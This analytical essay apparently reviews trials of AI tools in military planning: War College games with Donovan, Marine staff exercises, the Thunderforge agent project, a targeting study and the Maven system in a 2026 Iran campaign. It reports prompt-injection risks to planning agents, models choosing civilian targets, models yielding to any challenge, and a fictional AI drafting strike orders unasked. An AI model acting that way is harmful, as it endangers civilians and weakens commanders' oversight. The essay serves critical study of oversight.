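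Talking first has a weakness, because the transcript holds only what people said. If the planner forgets fuel, the tool produces a tidy order that omits it, and a reviewer who checks the order against the transcript won't catch the omission. The brigade's executive officer partly addressed this by having an AI tool write awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. This is a good use of an unreliable tool, because the staff lose only a minute on a bad question and may save the plan with a good one.

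Some evidence from outside the military also favours having a person do the first stage. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people took a single role in chains of AI agents that wrote short stories. When a person wrote the plan, readers rated the stories as creative as those from all-AI chains, but the stories differed more from one another, and this variety lasted through the later AI stages. Human reviewers added much less variety. In a comparison of all-human and all-AI chains, people more often dropped or transformed what they received, while the agents mostly paraphrased and elaborated.

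If planning agents behave similarly, a staff that wants COAs that differ in substance should have people write the first concepts. However, the experiment used an older model and tested stories, which don't have to meet practical limits such as fuel supply. Who drafts first may also affect how responsible people feel for the text. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help with writing mental-health support messages, participants who wrote first and revised with AI described a collaboration, while two who started from the system's text felt they were cleaning up after it. An officer who feels that way about an order may find the order harder to explain to a battalion commander.

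### Choosing what to hand over, and preparing for it

The brigade's captains recommend AI for jobs that involve a lot of clerical labour and little judgement, and they include drafting mission analysis among these. But only parts of mission analysis fit that description. Across the models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested, briefs met 72 per cent of the requirements about limits on what the force may do and 66 per cent of those about the higher headquarters' mission and intent, which the source documents largely state outright. The briefs met 41 per cent of the requirements for the analysis of forces and resources, and a still lower share of those about the commander's future decisions. A staff could therefore have AI draft the list of limits for officers to check, and work out for itself what the commander will need to know.

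In *Designing AI Integration*, Noll and McConnell (2026) offer what they call a process-based approach, which is more a method for preparing the AI to do a task than a rule for choosing one. Their student group at the college picked its task because it had no intelligence officer and an exercise required it to work out which of five possible plans the enemy was following.

The group first wrote reusable instructions for five staff products, with doctrinal references and formats. It then gave Claude a role, a scenario and a set of rules, which included citing sources and stopping to ask when information was missing or contradictory. It loaded the scenario documents and monitored the model's running notes so that earlier reports were not lost. Finally, it entered 40 reports verbatim, one at a time, and challenged the model's assessments.

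After the 40th report, Claude put the likelihood of an envelopment at 60 to 65 per cent and that of a different attack at 30 to 35 per cent. The students gave more weight than the model to heavy bridging equipment on the second route. They could have told it to change the weighting, but they kept its assessment as a contrary view. This was a good decision, because a correction would have hidden the disagreement from later readers. Noll and McConnell don't say which plan the enemy was following, so it's unclear whose judgement was better.

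The group has since started work on a prototype in which Claude acts as chief of staff and assigns work to eight specialist agents. The prototype's instructions require an intelligence assessment before any scheme of manoeuvre, and a logistics check whenever the agents develop courses of action. Both are sound rules that human staffs also follow. But the instructions that Noll and McConnell print don't require the chief-of-staff agent to wait for an officer to accept the intelligence assessment before the manoeuvre agent builds on it.

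## Army War College games: planners who trusted the first machine answer

In games at the US Army War College in the summer of 2025, planners turned to an AI tool much earlier than those at Fort Polk, who had worked out their defence before they used software to write it down. One War College team struggled to give up a bad answer from the tool. The college teaches senior officers, and its games come closer to strategy than most public trials. Two of them concerned a theatre army, the headquarters that runs the Army's share of a combatant command's campaigns, so they provide evidence about operational planning. A third dealt with national policy.

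The evidence is anecdotal, a word Wilcox and Metcalf themselves use in reporting the two games held in July. They give no team sizes, no transcripts and no results for planners who worked without the tool.

### Donovan's faults in the US Army North game

In late May 2025, the US Army War College tried Donovan, a tool from the American company Scale AI that gave officers access to OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The trial was a week-long game, classified secret, with staff officers from US Army North, the theatre army for North America. *Centaur in Training*, a War College *Issue Paper* by William Barry and Blair Wilcox, describes the game. Its summary calls this the first classified war game focused on war plans at the theatre army level. The college's partners were the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Global Information Dominance Experiment,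 a Pentagon programme that also paid for Donovan's licences.

Barry and Wilcox were hopeful at first. Seven months before the game, they offered planners an "untiring, unwavering advisor" in the college's online journal, War Room (2024), and said the technology was ready for corps and theatre armies.

*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) explains the faults in calculation, geography and memory that the game exposed. When asked how long a movement would take, Donovan produced a likely answer instead of calculating one. Suppose 200 vehicles, spaced 100 metres apart, have to drive 480 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour. The first vehicle arrives after 12 hours, and because the column is 20 kilometres long, the last arrives half an hour later. A model that predicts text might write "about ten hours", and nothing in the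 sentence would show that it had not done the calculation.

Donovan was also poor at spatial reasoning, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It could not retain earlier exchanges unless users deliberately managed this, so a fuel limit that staff entered on Monday could be missing from a plan drafted on Thursday.

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) had already noted that LLMs tend to struggle with distances and counting. It described an exercise in which students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting planned how to deter an adversary across a whole theatre. They used Hermes, an experimental Scale AI model supplied with doctrine and academic writing on deterrence. Hermes did well on questions about the enemy's doctrine, such as how a country employs its diesel submarines. Because Tadross worked for Scale AI,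 this praise is less reliable than the admission about distances.

A developer can fix most of the arithmetic errors by connecting the model to a calculator. Donovan didn't improve after the game, which Wilcox and Pfaff blame on procurement. The programme that funded the licences gave the government no way to pay for further development. Users can partly compensate through the instructions they give the model. Before the staff college's November 2025 war game, instructors taught students to tell the AI agent to use missile tables when calculating the probability of a kill, according to Small Wars Journal.

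### Thirty minutes with a flawed plan

On 18 July 2025, the War College ran a game about US Army Pacific, the theatre army for that region, as part of a course for theatre army staffs. Drawing on lessons from earlier games, the organisers discouraged the team that had Donovan from using it at the start. The team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed, which was still in an early phase.

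Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. For example, a plan might reinforce three islands in the first week when there are only enough ships for two. Each move may be feasible by itself, so the shortage becomes clear only when someone adds up the ships.

Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan could not work as written. One member still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and, in Wilcox and Metcalf's judgement, nearly lost the game as a result.

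The team showed automation bias when it followed a machine's wrong advice for half an hour, and when one member still cited the machine's approval after the others had found the flaw. It also showed anchoring by staying close to its first plan even after it had a good reason to abandon it.

But the team might have clung just as long to a plan from a confident colonel. The college could have tested this by giving the same flawed plan to several teams, telling half that an officer wrote it and half that a machine did. If both groups were equally slow to drop it, the cause would be starting from someone else's finished draft. If only the teams that believed a machine wrote it were slow, the cause would be deference to the machine. The answer matters for training, because warnings about AI would do little for planners who cling to any first draft.

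A busy staff has a strong motive to start from a draft, whoever writes it. In *Neocentaur*, published by the Modern War Institute two months before the game, Barry and Wilcox quote a division operations officer who told them that with too few people or too little experience in a crisis, it is easier "to edit than create". They call a human-machine team a centaur when a person directs it, after the creature with a human head on an animal's body, and a minotaur when the machine directs it, after the monster with a bull's head. Barry and Wilcox worry about "minotaur drift", in which people who are supposed to oversee a tool gradually let it lead.

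The tool had a narrower job in the War College's Pacific Strategy game. Over three days, students planned a campaign over a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, from the six-month crisis before it through the fighting, with some help from LLMs. Faculty members used an LLM to work out what happened when the two sides' plans met. War Room reports that the faculty decided the outcome of large battles themselves, and the LLM then estimated the losses of major units. Instructors removed details it occasionally made up, and human review was the last step before students received a report.

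The faculty were well placed to review these reports because they already knew who had won. They had less protection against the LLM's mistakes earlier, when they asked it to compare the two plans and recommend an outcome without telling it what to look for. Its comparison used three criteria: the balance of risk and decisiveness, the use of forces across land, sea, air and other domains, and work with allies. These happened to match the curriculum. If the LLM had left out supply, a faculty team that began with its comparison might have overlooked supply too, much as the Pacific team overlooked its resource limits.

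### Marine planning teams that lost interest in the tool

At the Marine Corps' staff college, planners more often neglected their AI tool than trusted it too much. The college ran five joint planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year, and a few students had access to an LLM in four of them. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate, studied how students used it through surveys and the vendor's usage records.

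Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in the later steps. Many started out enthusiastic but became frustrated when they couldn't turn a prompt into something useful. They could also ask colleagues. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialty, felt little need for the tool, and often found its answers redundant.

The students who kept using the tool in the later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence may have brought better results, but acknowledge that these students were a self-selected group. Selection alone could produce the whole improvement. Suppose 20 students try the tool and eight get good answers, so 40 per cent are satisfied. If ten of the 12 dissatisfied students give up, eight of the remaining ten are satisfied, or 80 per cent, although nobody's answers have improved. The students also rated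 the answers themselves. Planners who trust a tool too much would also give it high marks, as the Pacific team might have done in its first half hour.

It is unclear why one group relied on its tool and the other gradually moved away from it. In the Pacific game, the whole team had Donovan and was playing to win, whereas only a few Marine students had an LLM and the rest worked as usual. The models may also have differed.

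Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to bring in AI output at fixed checkpoints, such as the comparison of courses of action (COAs), so that they do not treat the tool as a novelty. Scheduled use would keep teams from neglecting it, but could also give planners more machine drafts to anchor on. The order of work matters a great deal, because Chapa and Cantu propose that team members compare the machine's recommendation with their own analysis, which they must already have done.

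### Whether an LLM can raise what nobody has mentioned

On 1 July 2025, Army officers on the basic course for strategists used Donovan in a national policy exercise where they had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply adopt the first answer they saw.

The students may still have moved towards Donovan's answer. The published account does not describe the real policies, but in a hypothetical case, students who would have proposed only a diplomatic protest on their own might have settled on heavy sanctions after Donovan recommended a military strike. Their final policy would be milder than Donovan's but harsher than the one they would have chosen alone. Showing how much Donovan influenced the students would have required a comparison group that never saw its answer.

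At the end, the lead facilitator said that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan never prompted the students to consider it.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from this omission that generative AI reasons only by induction, projecting from earlier examples, and by its nature cannot reason abductively. Abduction means forming a new hypothesis for a situation that familiar patterns do not cover. For instance, if the enemy abandons a strong position on a river for no visible reason, an officer might guess that they intend to open a dam upstream. War is full of such situations, so if Wilcox and Metcalf are right, an LLM will fail a staff when the staff most needs a new idea. They add that no amount of prompting would help.

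Taiwan is a poor example of a new idea, because it must be among the most common subjects in writing about Chinese strategy, and GPT-4o learned from an enormous body of text. Donovan could have connected a Chinese cyber-attack with Taiwan by repeating a familiar association, which is the inductive work that Wilcox and Metcalf say it can do. The students missed the connection too, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason abductively. The account also does not say whether anyone asked Donovan which regional interests the proposals had neglected, so the exercise does not support the claim about prompting.

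Barry and Wilcox had already made the argument about abduction in the Modern War Institute article in May. The July exercise therefore illustrated a view that one of its reporters already held, and was a weak test of it.

Later AI results count against the general claim that machines are by design incapable of abduction. AI systems have proved mathematical results that had defeated experts for decades. No training text contained those proofs, and to find one, a system has to guess which unproven intermediate step is worth trying, which is at least close to abduction. A supporter of Wilcox and Metcalf could reply that it is much easier to tell whether a guess has worked in mathematics than in a policy discussion. That is a fair reason to doubt that the skill carries over fully to strategy, but it does not support the claim that machines are incapable of it by design.

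A model that can form new hypotheses may still not offer one unless asked. A test at the War College in early 2026 gives some idea of how newer models behave in discussion. For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) had faculty panels give four commercial models the college's oral examination, with unscripted follow-up questions. All four passed without access to the course materials. Claude averaged 3.98 on the college's scale, where 4.33 is the top mark, and the other three averaged between 3.28 and 3.38. There were only eight examiners, and they knew they were grading AI models.

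Gemini described Chinese activities in detail but did not use the word "China" until an examiner pressed it, and ChatGPT discussed only historical adversaries until told to discuss current ones. Claude and Grok named China without prompting. Because the models differed, an omission by one model in 2025 is weak evidence about LLMs in general. Boyce and colleagues take a more sympathetic view of the Taiwan exercise. They see in it the same gap between knowing strategic frameworks and judging a situation that they found in the examination.

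They also found that all four models gave way when challenged. When an examiner told Claude that it had made a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." Such a model would probably have dropped the flawed Pacific plan as soon as a player objected, but it might equally have dropped a good one, so a staff learns little from its agreement. Someone still has to count the ships to find out whether the objection is sound.

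### The War College's working rules

Wilcox and Metcalf think the technology changes too quickly for checklists, so they offer broad principles instead. They also use these principles to argue against handing staff work to AI agents, but they report no test of them. Scale AI would like to see much wider adoption, but its *Agentic Warfare* is right that AI-enabled war games in general produce "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchases.

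The first rule is to spend time on a problem before putting it to an AI tool. In the July games, the Pacific team started without Donovan and still accepted the tool's plan, which suggests that a delay alone is not enough. Planners need to use the delay to produce something they can check the machine's answer against. A one-page list of the available ships, fuel and air-defence missiles might have exposed the plan's flaw in minutes.

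Planners should also make the model fail in training before they use it for real operations. An instructor could have them work out the convoy's 12½ hours by hand and then ask the tool for the same figure. They will probably remember an answer they can prove wrong longer than a lecture on the limits of AI. The lesson can go out of date, though. An officer who learned in 2025 that LLMs cannot do sums may spend an hour rechecking the arithmetic of a newer tool with a built-in calculator and never ask what its plan leaves out. Staffs would have to repeat the exercise with each new model.

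The last rule is that planners own the plan, since the officer who briefs it also answers for its consequences. If they feel their understanding slipping, they should stop at once and work without the tool until they have recovered it. This is sensible but hard to follow, because people who have lost track of a plan are often the last to notice. Colleagues can listen for signs. "The machine said it was okay" was one, because the speaker offered the tool's approval as a reason and did not explain how the plan would be supplied.

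A chief of staff could also ask a planner to explain the plan with the screen switched off. This check has to come early enough to leave time to work out a plan by hand.

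## Thunderforge: AI agents in theatre-level planning

Thunderforge is a Pentagon project to build AI agents into the regular planning of two combatant commands: Indo-Pacific Command, whose main concern is China, and European Command, whose main concern is Russia. The War College's planners, by contrast, used a chatbot in a single game. Planning at the two commands' headquarters ranges from operational to strategic, so Thunderforge is the publicly known case closest to strategic planning. Officials described the project when they announced it in March 2025, but most of the later detail comes from Scale AI, which leads the work.

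### What the Pentagon bought

Thunderforge's buyer is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Scale AI supplies the agents, Microsoft supplies LLMs, and the defence company Anduril supplies Lattice, which combines data from drones and other sensors. The contract is for a prototype, and DIU did not disclose its value, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*.

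The Defense Innovation Unit wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft operation plans and orders, and war-game courses of action automatically. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* quotes the unit's request for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment".

DIU named three uses for the first version: campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. If Indo-Pacific Command were planning to defend an allied group of islands, campaign development would cover the order of operations, such as whether to reinforce the islands before clearing the sea route to them. Resource allocation would divide scarce tanker aircraft and missiles between the islands and the command's other commitments. Strategic assessment might cover whether the command's exercises and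 patrols are deterring an enemy attack.

In 2025, much of the case for Thunderforge was that it would reduce drudgery. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes staff officers who spend hundreds of hours collecting readiness reports, transport timetables and stockpile figures from incompatible computer systems. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) instead treats estimates and warning orders as paperwork that AI already handles with ease, and says Thunderforge concentrates on steps that need more expertise and judgement, such as COA development. Those steps are harder to review, because an officer can check a stockpile figure against a record but not a judgement about which of two campaigns would better deter an enemy.

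It is also unclear whether the agents mainly write plans or criticise them. An IEEE Spectrum article, quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes agents that examine war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners neglected. In the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, agents "refine proposed courses of action". This matters because staff can anchor on a machine's first draft if agents write the courses of action, but not if agents only criticise plans that people have written.

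### From a planner's question to a set of options

Scale AI describes three layers of software. A planner for the islands might type, "Compare reinforcement by sea and by air if the main port closes in the first week." The agent layer turns this into instructions for the simulation layer, which runs the scenario. Agents then collect the results, write a report and answer the planner's questions about it. Other agents can change some variables and start more runs without waiting for a person. The system may run thousands of variations, then present a structured set of scenarios from which planners select options for the commander.

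One of the first simulators that Scale AI connected is SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It models operations from the seabed to space, including cyber and electronic warfare, and runs faster than real time.

Specialist analysts operate most of the Pentagon's hundreds of models. A run can take days, and Scale AI says that modelling is often the first step staffs drop in a crisis. This is the best argument for Thunderforge, because a staff in a hurry would otherwise have no simulation. But the analysts also know what each model leaves out. If a planner asked about a closed port, an analyst might explain that the model cannot represent damaged cranes, while an agent might run the scenario without mentioning it.

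The table sets the published workflow beside the approvals and checks that the public documents leave open.

| Stage | What the public documents describe | What is not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Agents search databases and summarise reports | Who accepts an enemy estimate before other agents use it |
| Developing COAs | Agents draft, refine or criticise COAs | Whether officers write any themselves, and who discards drafts |
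| Simulation | Agents call models such as SAFE-SiM | Who confirms that the model suits the question |
| Further runs | Agents adjust variables and run the model again | Which variables they may change, and who sees the failed runs |
| Selection | Planners choose from a structured set of scenarios | How the software ranks the scenarios and how many it shows |
| Decision | The commander decides | Which assumptions and rejected options the commander sees |

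The assurances about human control are mostly general. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said in February 2025 that AI was "not a replacement for human decisions". Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper for European governments, is more specific. It proposes that, in the near term, agents could draft COAs but would need human approval for operational tasking and explicit authorisation for escalation or strikes. These approvals come after the agents have shaped the plan. The commands may well have assigned reviewers to earlier stages in documents they have good reason not to publish.

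Scale AI calls this a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", much as Colonel Ohlund did in the DASH trials, but planners who choose between COAs are still in the loop. During the automatic re-runs, they are at most on the loop, and only if someone is monitoring the runs.

The company eventually wants to feed live intelligence into the system so that plans "self-heal" as conditions change. It says the system cannot do this yet. If it becomes possible, it will complicate the reviews through which a theatre plan reaches the Secretary of Defense. For example, if a port closed after the Secretary approved the islands plan, the agents might reroute the reinforcements through another country, and the command's plan would then depend on permission that country's government has not given.

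### Status in late 2026 and the 36 per cent figure

Indo-Pacific Command planned to try Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which its headquarters faces a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the staff was already using an LLM to assess courses of action and would now add agents and simulation. IEEE Spectrum reported a test of Thunderforge in a June 2025 tabletop exercise, probably Pacific Sentry, and described the project as still in its early stages.

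Scale AI wrote in January 2026 that testing was under way at both commands. In its July paper, it describes the planning systems as still under development and testing, but also refers to agentic systems "already working in U.S. combatant commands". By October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an item in Breaking Defense, called the technology "deployed". The safest reading is that staff at the two headquarters can use a prototype while tests continue, which would make these descriptions compatible.

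Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports a fivefold increase in a September 2025 agreement with Scale AI, but describes the agreement's purpose only as sifting data and assisting decisions. The size of the contract is not evidence that Thunderforge works.

The most prominent claim about results comes from a Scale AI page advertising an eBook. The page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, offers to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* makes the narrower claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality, in independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

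Mission analysis is only one of the seven planning steps. If a theatre plan takes 50 weeks and mission analysis takes ten, cutting mission analysis by 36 per cent saves 3.6 weeks, or about 7 per cent of the total. If "36% faster" instead means that the teams worked at 1.36 times the normal speed, the saving is about 2.6 weeks.

The comparison with control groups is a strength, since most trials of planning tools have none. But the summary omits the number of teams and who graded the output. It also doesn't name the tool, so the figure may not come from a test of Thunderforge. Scale AI acknowledges the lack of comparative evidence in its policy brief on war games, and wants the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without agents in every major war game that uses AI.

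No government evaluation of Thunderforge appears to be public. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that the Pentagon fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. These teams could at least measure how long officers spend checking the agents' work.

### What an approver would have to catch

Bryce Goodman, who leads the project for DIU, has said that an LLM might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Anyone who looks at a map will notice that error, but a political assumption inside a simulation is much harder to see.

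Suppose the agents simulate the islands plan 10,000 times and it succeeds 8,000 times. With so many runs, chance alone would shift the result by less than one percentage point, so a briefing slide could give an 80 per cent chance of success with a very narrow margin of error. But in every run, a neighbouring ally opened its airfields on the first day. If the ally is only 60 per cent likely to do that, and the plan succeeds one time in five without the airfields, the chance of success is:

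(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.56

Running the simulations a million more times would not correct the 80 per cent figure, because every run would contain the same assumption. The approver has to ask what stayed fixed in the simulations. Whether that assumption holds may depend on the ally's domestic politics, and an ambassador's assessment of those is probably better than the staff's or the software's.

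Searching through many plans can also favour plans that were merely lucky in simulation. If agents simulate 1,000 plans 100 times each, and every plan has a 50 per cent chance of success, the luckiest will probably succeed about 66 times and look clearly better than the rest. Running more simulations of the leading plans would expose the luck, but it would not correct for a flaw in the simulator. If the model lets ships reload their missiles instantly at sea, an automated search will favour plans that rely on this.

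AI can also simulate the enemy inaccurately. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI-powered adversary in a war game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, and notes that this use of AI has received far less attention than decision support. If the same LLM drafts a plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same option in both roles. For example, a plan with no answer to a blockade would do well in a simulation where the enemy never tries one.

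A real enemy could also interfere with the agents. Scale AI warns that instructions hidden in a report or email could lead the agents to produce plausible but wrong COAs, which people then approve under time pressure. In its July paper, it also warns of "wrong influence", when recommendations end deliberation too early or draw attention to the wrong issue. An officer could check every statement in a briefing on the islands and still miss that the agents had steered the discussion towards air reinforcement.

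### Civilian targets in simulated crises

An approver would also need to look for unlawful targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how LLMs choose targets when acting for nations in a simulated conflict. The study ran 90 multi-turn simulations, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose from a catalogue of actions. Drinkall measured how often the models picked civilian or dual-use targets (such as a power station that serves both a base and a city) and scored how much civilian harm they would accept.

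All three models attacked civilian objects in breach of the law of war, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, with a mean harm score of 28.4, while Gemini averaged 0.90, with a score of 17.6. Across the study, the mean harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The models may have become less restrained as the fighting went on, or the crisis may have left them with fewer mild options. Either way, lawful recommendations on the first day give a reviewer only weak evidence that recommendations on the fifth will be lawful.

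These were general-purpose models, now well behind the best available, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models also chose by themselves, whereas in a headquarters, targeting officers and lawyers would examine the list. The figures are therefore a better guide to how much these reviewers might have to catch than to how many unlawful strikes would take place.

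Llama chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, and this gap between the models may matter more than any one score. Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. Scale AI recommends systems that mix models from several suppliers. In such a system, a routine software update could change the kinds of targets a staff sees without any commander deciding to accept more risk. The commands would need to repeat tests like Drinkall's whenever they change a model.

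### Whether to rebuild the staff around agents

A headquarters can add agents to its existing sections or reorganise itself around them. Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer examine reorganisation in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025). According to Wilcox and Metcalf's summary, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the staff structure modern armies inherited from Napoleon may no longer be valid.

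Scale AI, which would profit from the change, makes a similar argument. It says a theatre plan can take two years and a small adjustment can take months. The battlefield may change in the meantime, as it did when small drones spread in Ukraine.

The strongest reason to reorganise is that faster drafting does little to shorten the time papers spend waiting for responses. If an officer needs one day to write a logistics estimate and the other sections take four days to respond, a tool that writes it instantly reduces five days to four. In a headquarters built around agents, software could check the shipping for each course of action while the planners were still discussing it.

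But some of that waiting is useful, because it gives the sections time to disagree. For example, the operations section may want to reinforce three islands when the logistics section has ships for only two. Scale AI expects agents to take over many of the sections' functions, including weighing some of the trade-offs. The agents might then settle on two islands on their own, and the commander would never learn that borrowing ships from another command could have made it possible to reinforce the third.

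Wilcox and Metcalf object that commanders would lose control of processes they cannot understand. Besides mistakes, they fear that a staff run by agents would separate the use of force from the people responsible for keeping it tied to its political purpose. They draw hard cases from the historian Lawrence Freedman, such as a local initiative that ends up replacing the goals of the whole operation. If the defence of the islands went so well that the command could seize an enemy port, agents that score plans by military success would probably recommend doing so. But the President may have wanted a limited war that the enemy could end without humiliation.

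A supporter of agents could reply that no commander follows everything a large human staff does, and that a commander can understand a plan without knowing how each part was produced. Some of Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence is also dated. They cite the War College's finding that an LLM was weak in calculation, geography and memory, but Thunderforge passes much of the calculation to simulators. They accept that the technology will improve, and base their argument on the moral and mental problems that would remain.

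Their case is most persuasive when time is short. They open with a fictional crisis in which one AI system gives an officer 60 seconds to authorise an attack. Another has already drafted strike orders and a notification to NATO under Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence clause, without being asked. Thunderforge's ordinary planning leaves weeks or months for questions, so a commander has a fair chance to understand the plan. Scale AI hopes to build self-healing plans, which would bring the same software much closer to the fictional crisis.

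### Good advice that nobody can explain

Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair's *Alien Oracles* (2025), as Wilcox and Metcalf summarize it, suggests that commanders may become the agents of advanced AI systems and carry out strategies that are valid but incomprehensible. Wilcox and Metcalf regard this as speculation, but the problem is worth taking seriously because a commander who rejects every plan that nobody can explain will sometimes reject the best one, and people may die as a result. An enemy with similar software might follow its advice without an explanation.

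Chess players trust a program's move before they understand it, because such programs have beaten the best human players for decades. A theatre command has no comparable record for an AI planning system. To be 95 per cent confident that the system's advice fails less than one time in 20, the command would need to see about 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. No command will fight enough wars to collect that record. It could run thousands of simulated wars, but it would mainly learn whether the advice works in the simulator.

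Scale AI warns that a system's explanation for its recommendation can be convincing and still hide error or manipulation, so it would rely instead on tested behaviour and independent verification. It also suggests giving systems more freedom where the effects are largely reversible and less where they could escalate a war. A commander might therefore follow an unexplained recommendation to move six tanker aircraft to a northern airfield, since they can fly back the next day, but refuse one to strike first.

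Even moving the tankers may need consent from outside the headquarters. If the airfield belongs to an ally, its government will ask why the aircraft have to be there, and may reasonably refuse if planners can only say that the software recommended it.

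## Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

Planners using Thunderforge normally have weeks or months to question a plan. Once a war begins, a headquarters must turn its plan into hundreds of decisions a day about what to strike, when, and with which weapon. US Central Command, the combatant command for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to do this in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The evidence is therefore about an operational-level campaign, though each decision to strike was tactical.

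### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current system as a map display that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

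Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in an image. The user can select the target and compare the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. An algorithm ranks these options by factors such as time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

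In Iran, Maven also gave the units that carried out strikes courses of action (COAs), which included the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These were small plans, like the COAs in the DASH trials.

Analysts are supposed to confirm the labels that Maven's computer vision assigns, which have often been wrong. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has improved since then.

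### The checks before a commander approves

A target can begin as a new detection or as an old entry in a database. Under American joint doctrine, intelligence analysts then vet it by checking that the information about it is sound. The command validates it by checking that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The table shows how a target moves through these stages.

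| Stage | Who does it | What software does | Whether software shortened it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the target | Intelligence analysts | Labels objects in images and video | Yes for new detections, unclear for re-checking old entries |
| Nominating it | Targeting officers | Gathers the sources on one map and moves the target into a workflow | Yes |
| Vetting the intelligence | Analysts, some from outside the command | Shows the evidence together, warns of outdated entries | Yes for collecting evidence, unknown for judging it |
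| Legal review and estimate of civilian harm | Military lawyers and targeting specialists | Models weapon effects for the estimate of harm | Unclear for the estimate, unknown for the legal review |
| Matching a weapon to the target | Operations staff | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons | Yes |
| Approval | The commander, or an officer with delegated authority | Presents the target and the options | Information arrives sooner, but the time spent deciding is not public |
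| Strike and damage assessment | The strike unit, then analysts | Passes on the order, shows the site afterwards | Yes for the order, unclear for a full assessment |

The clearest savings come from moving information between people and systems. There is much less evidence about the stages where someone has to decide whether the information is right.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–24, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, they matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

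The two numbers seem to count different things. The 20 are the people in the corps' cell, while the 2,000 are the staff who supported the older cell. The corps also relied on people outside its cell, such as those who operated satellites, maintained the software and kept the target database, whom the figure of 20 apparently excludes. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) credits the corps with cutting the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but the assessment that CSIS quotes describes a hundredfold difference in staff.

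The time available to review each target depends on the number of people doing the work. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts could spend a little over 14 minutes of working time on each of 1,000 targets in a day, including every check. With 2,000 people, each target could get 24 working hours. The number of people Central Command assigned to this work in Iran is not public, so the example only shows how much of the checking a 20-person cell would have to leave to software or to people elsewhere.

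### How fast Central Command struck

CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Stanley wrote in a sworn declaration that AI helped the military attack 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, with slightly more munitions than targets. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) quotes Stanley's total for the air war, 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

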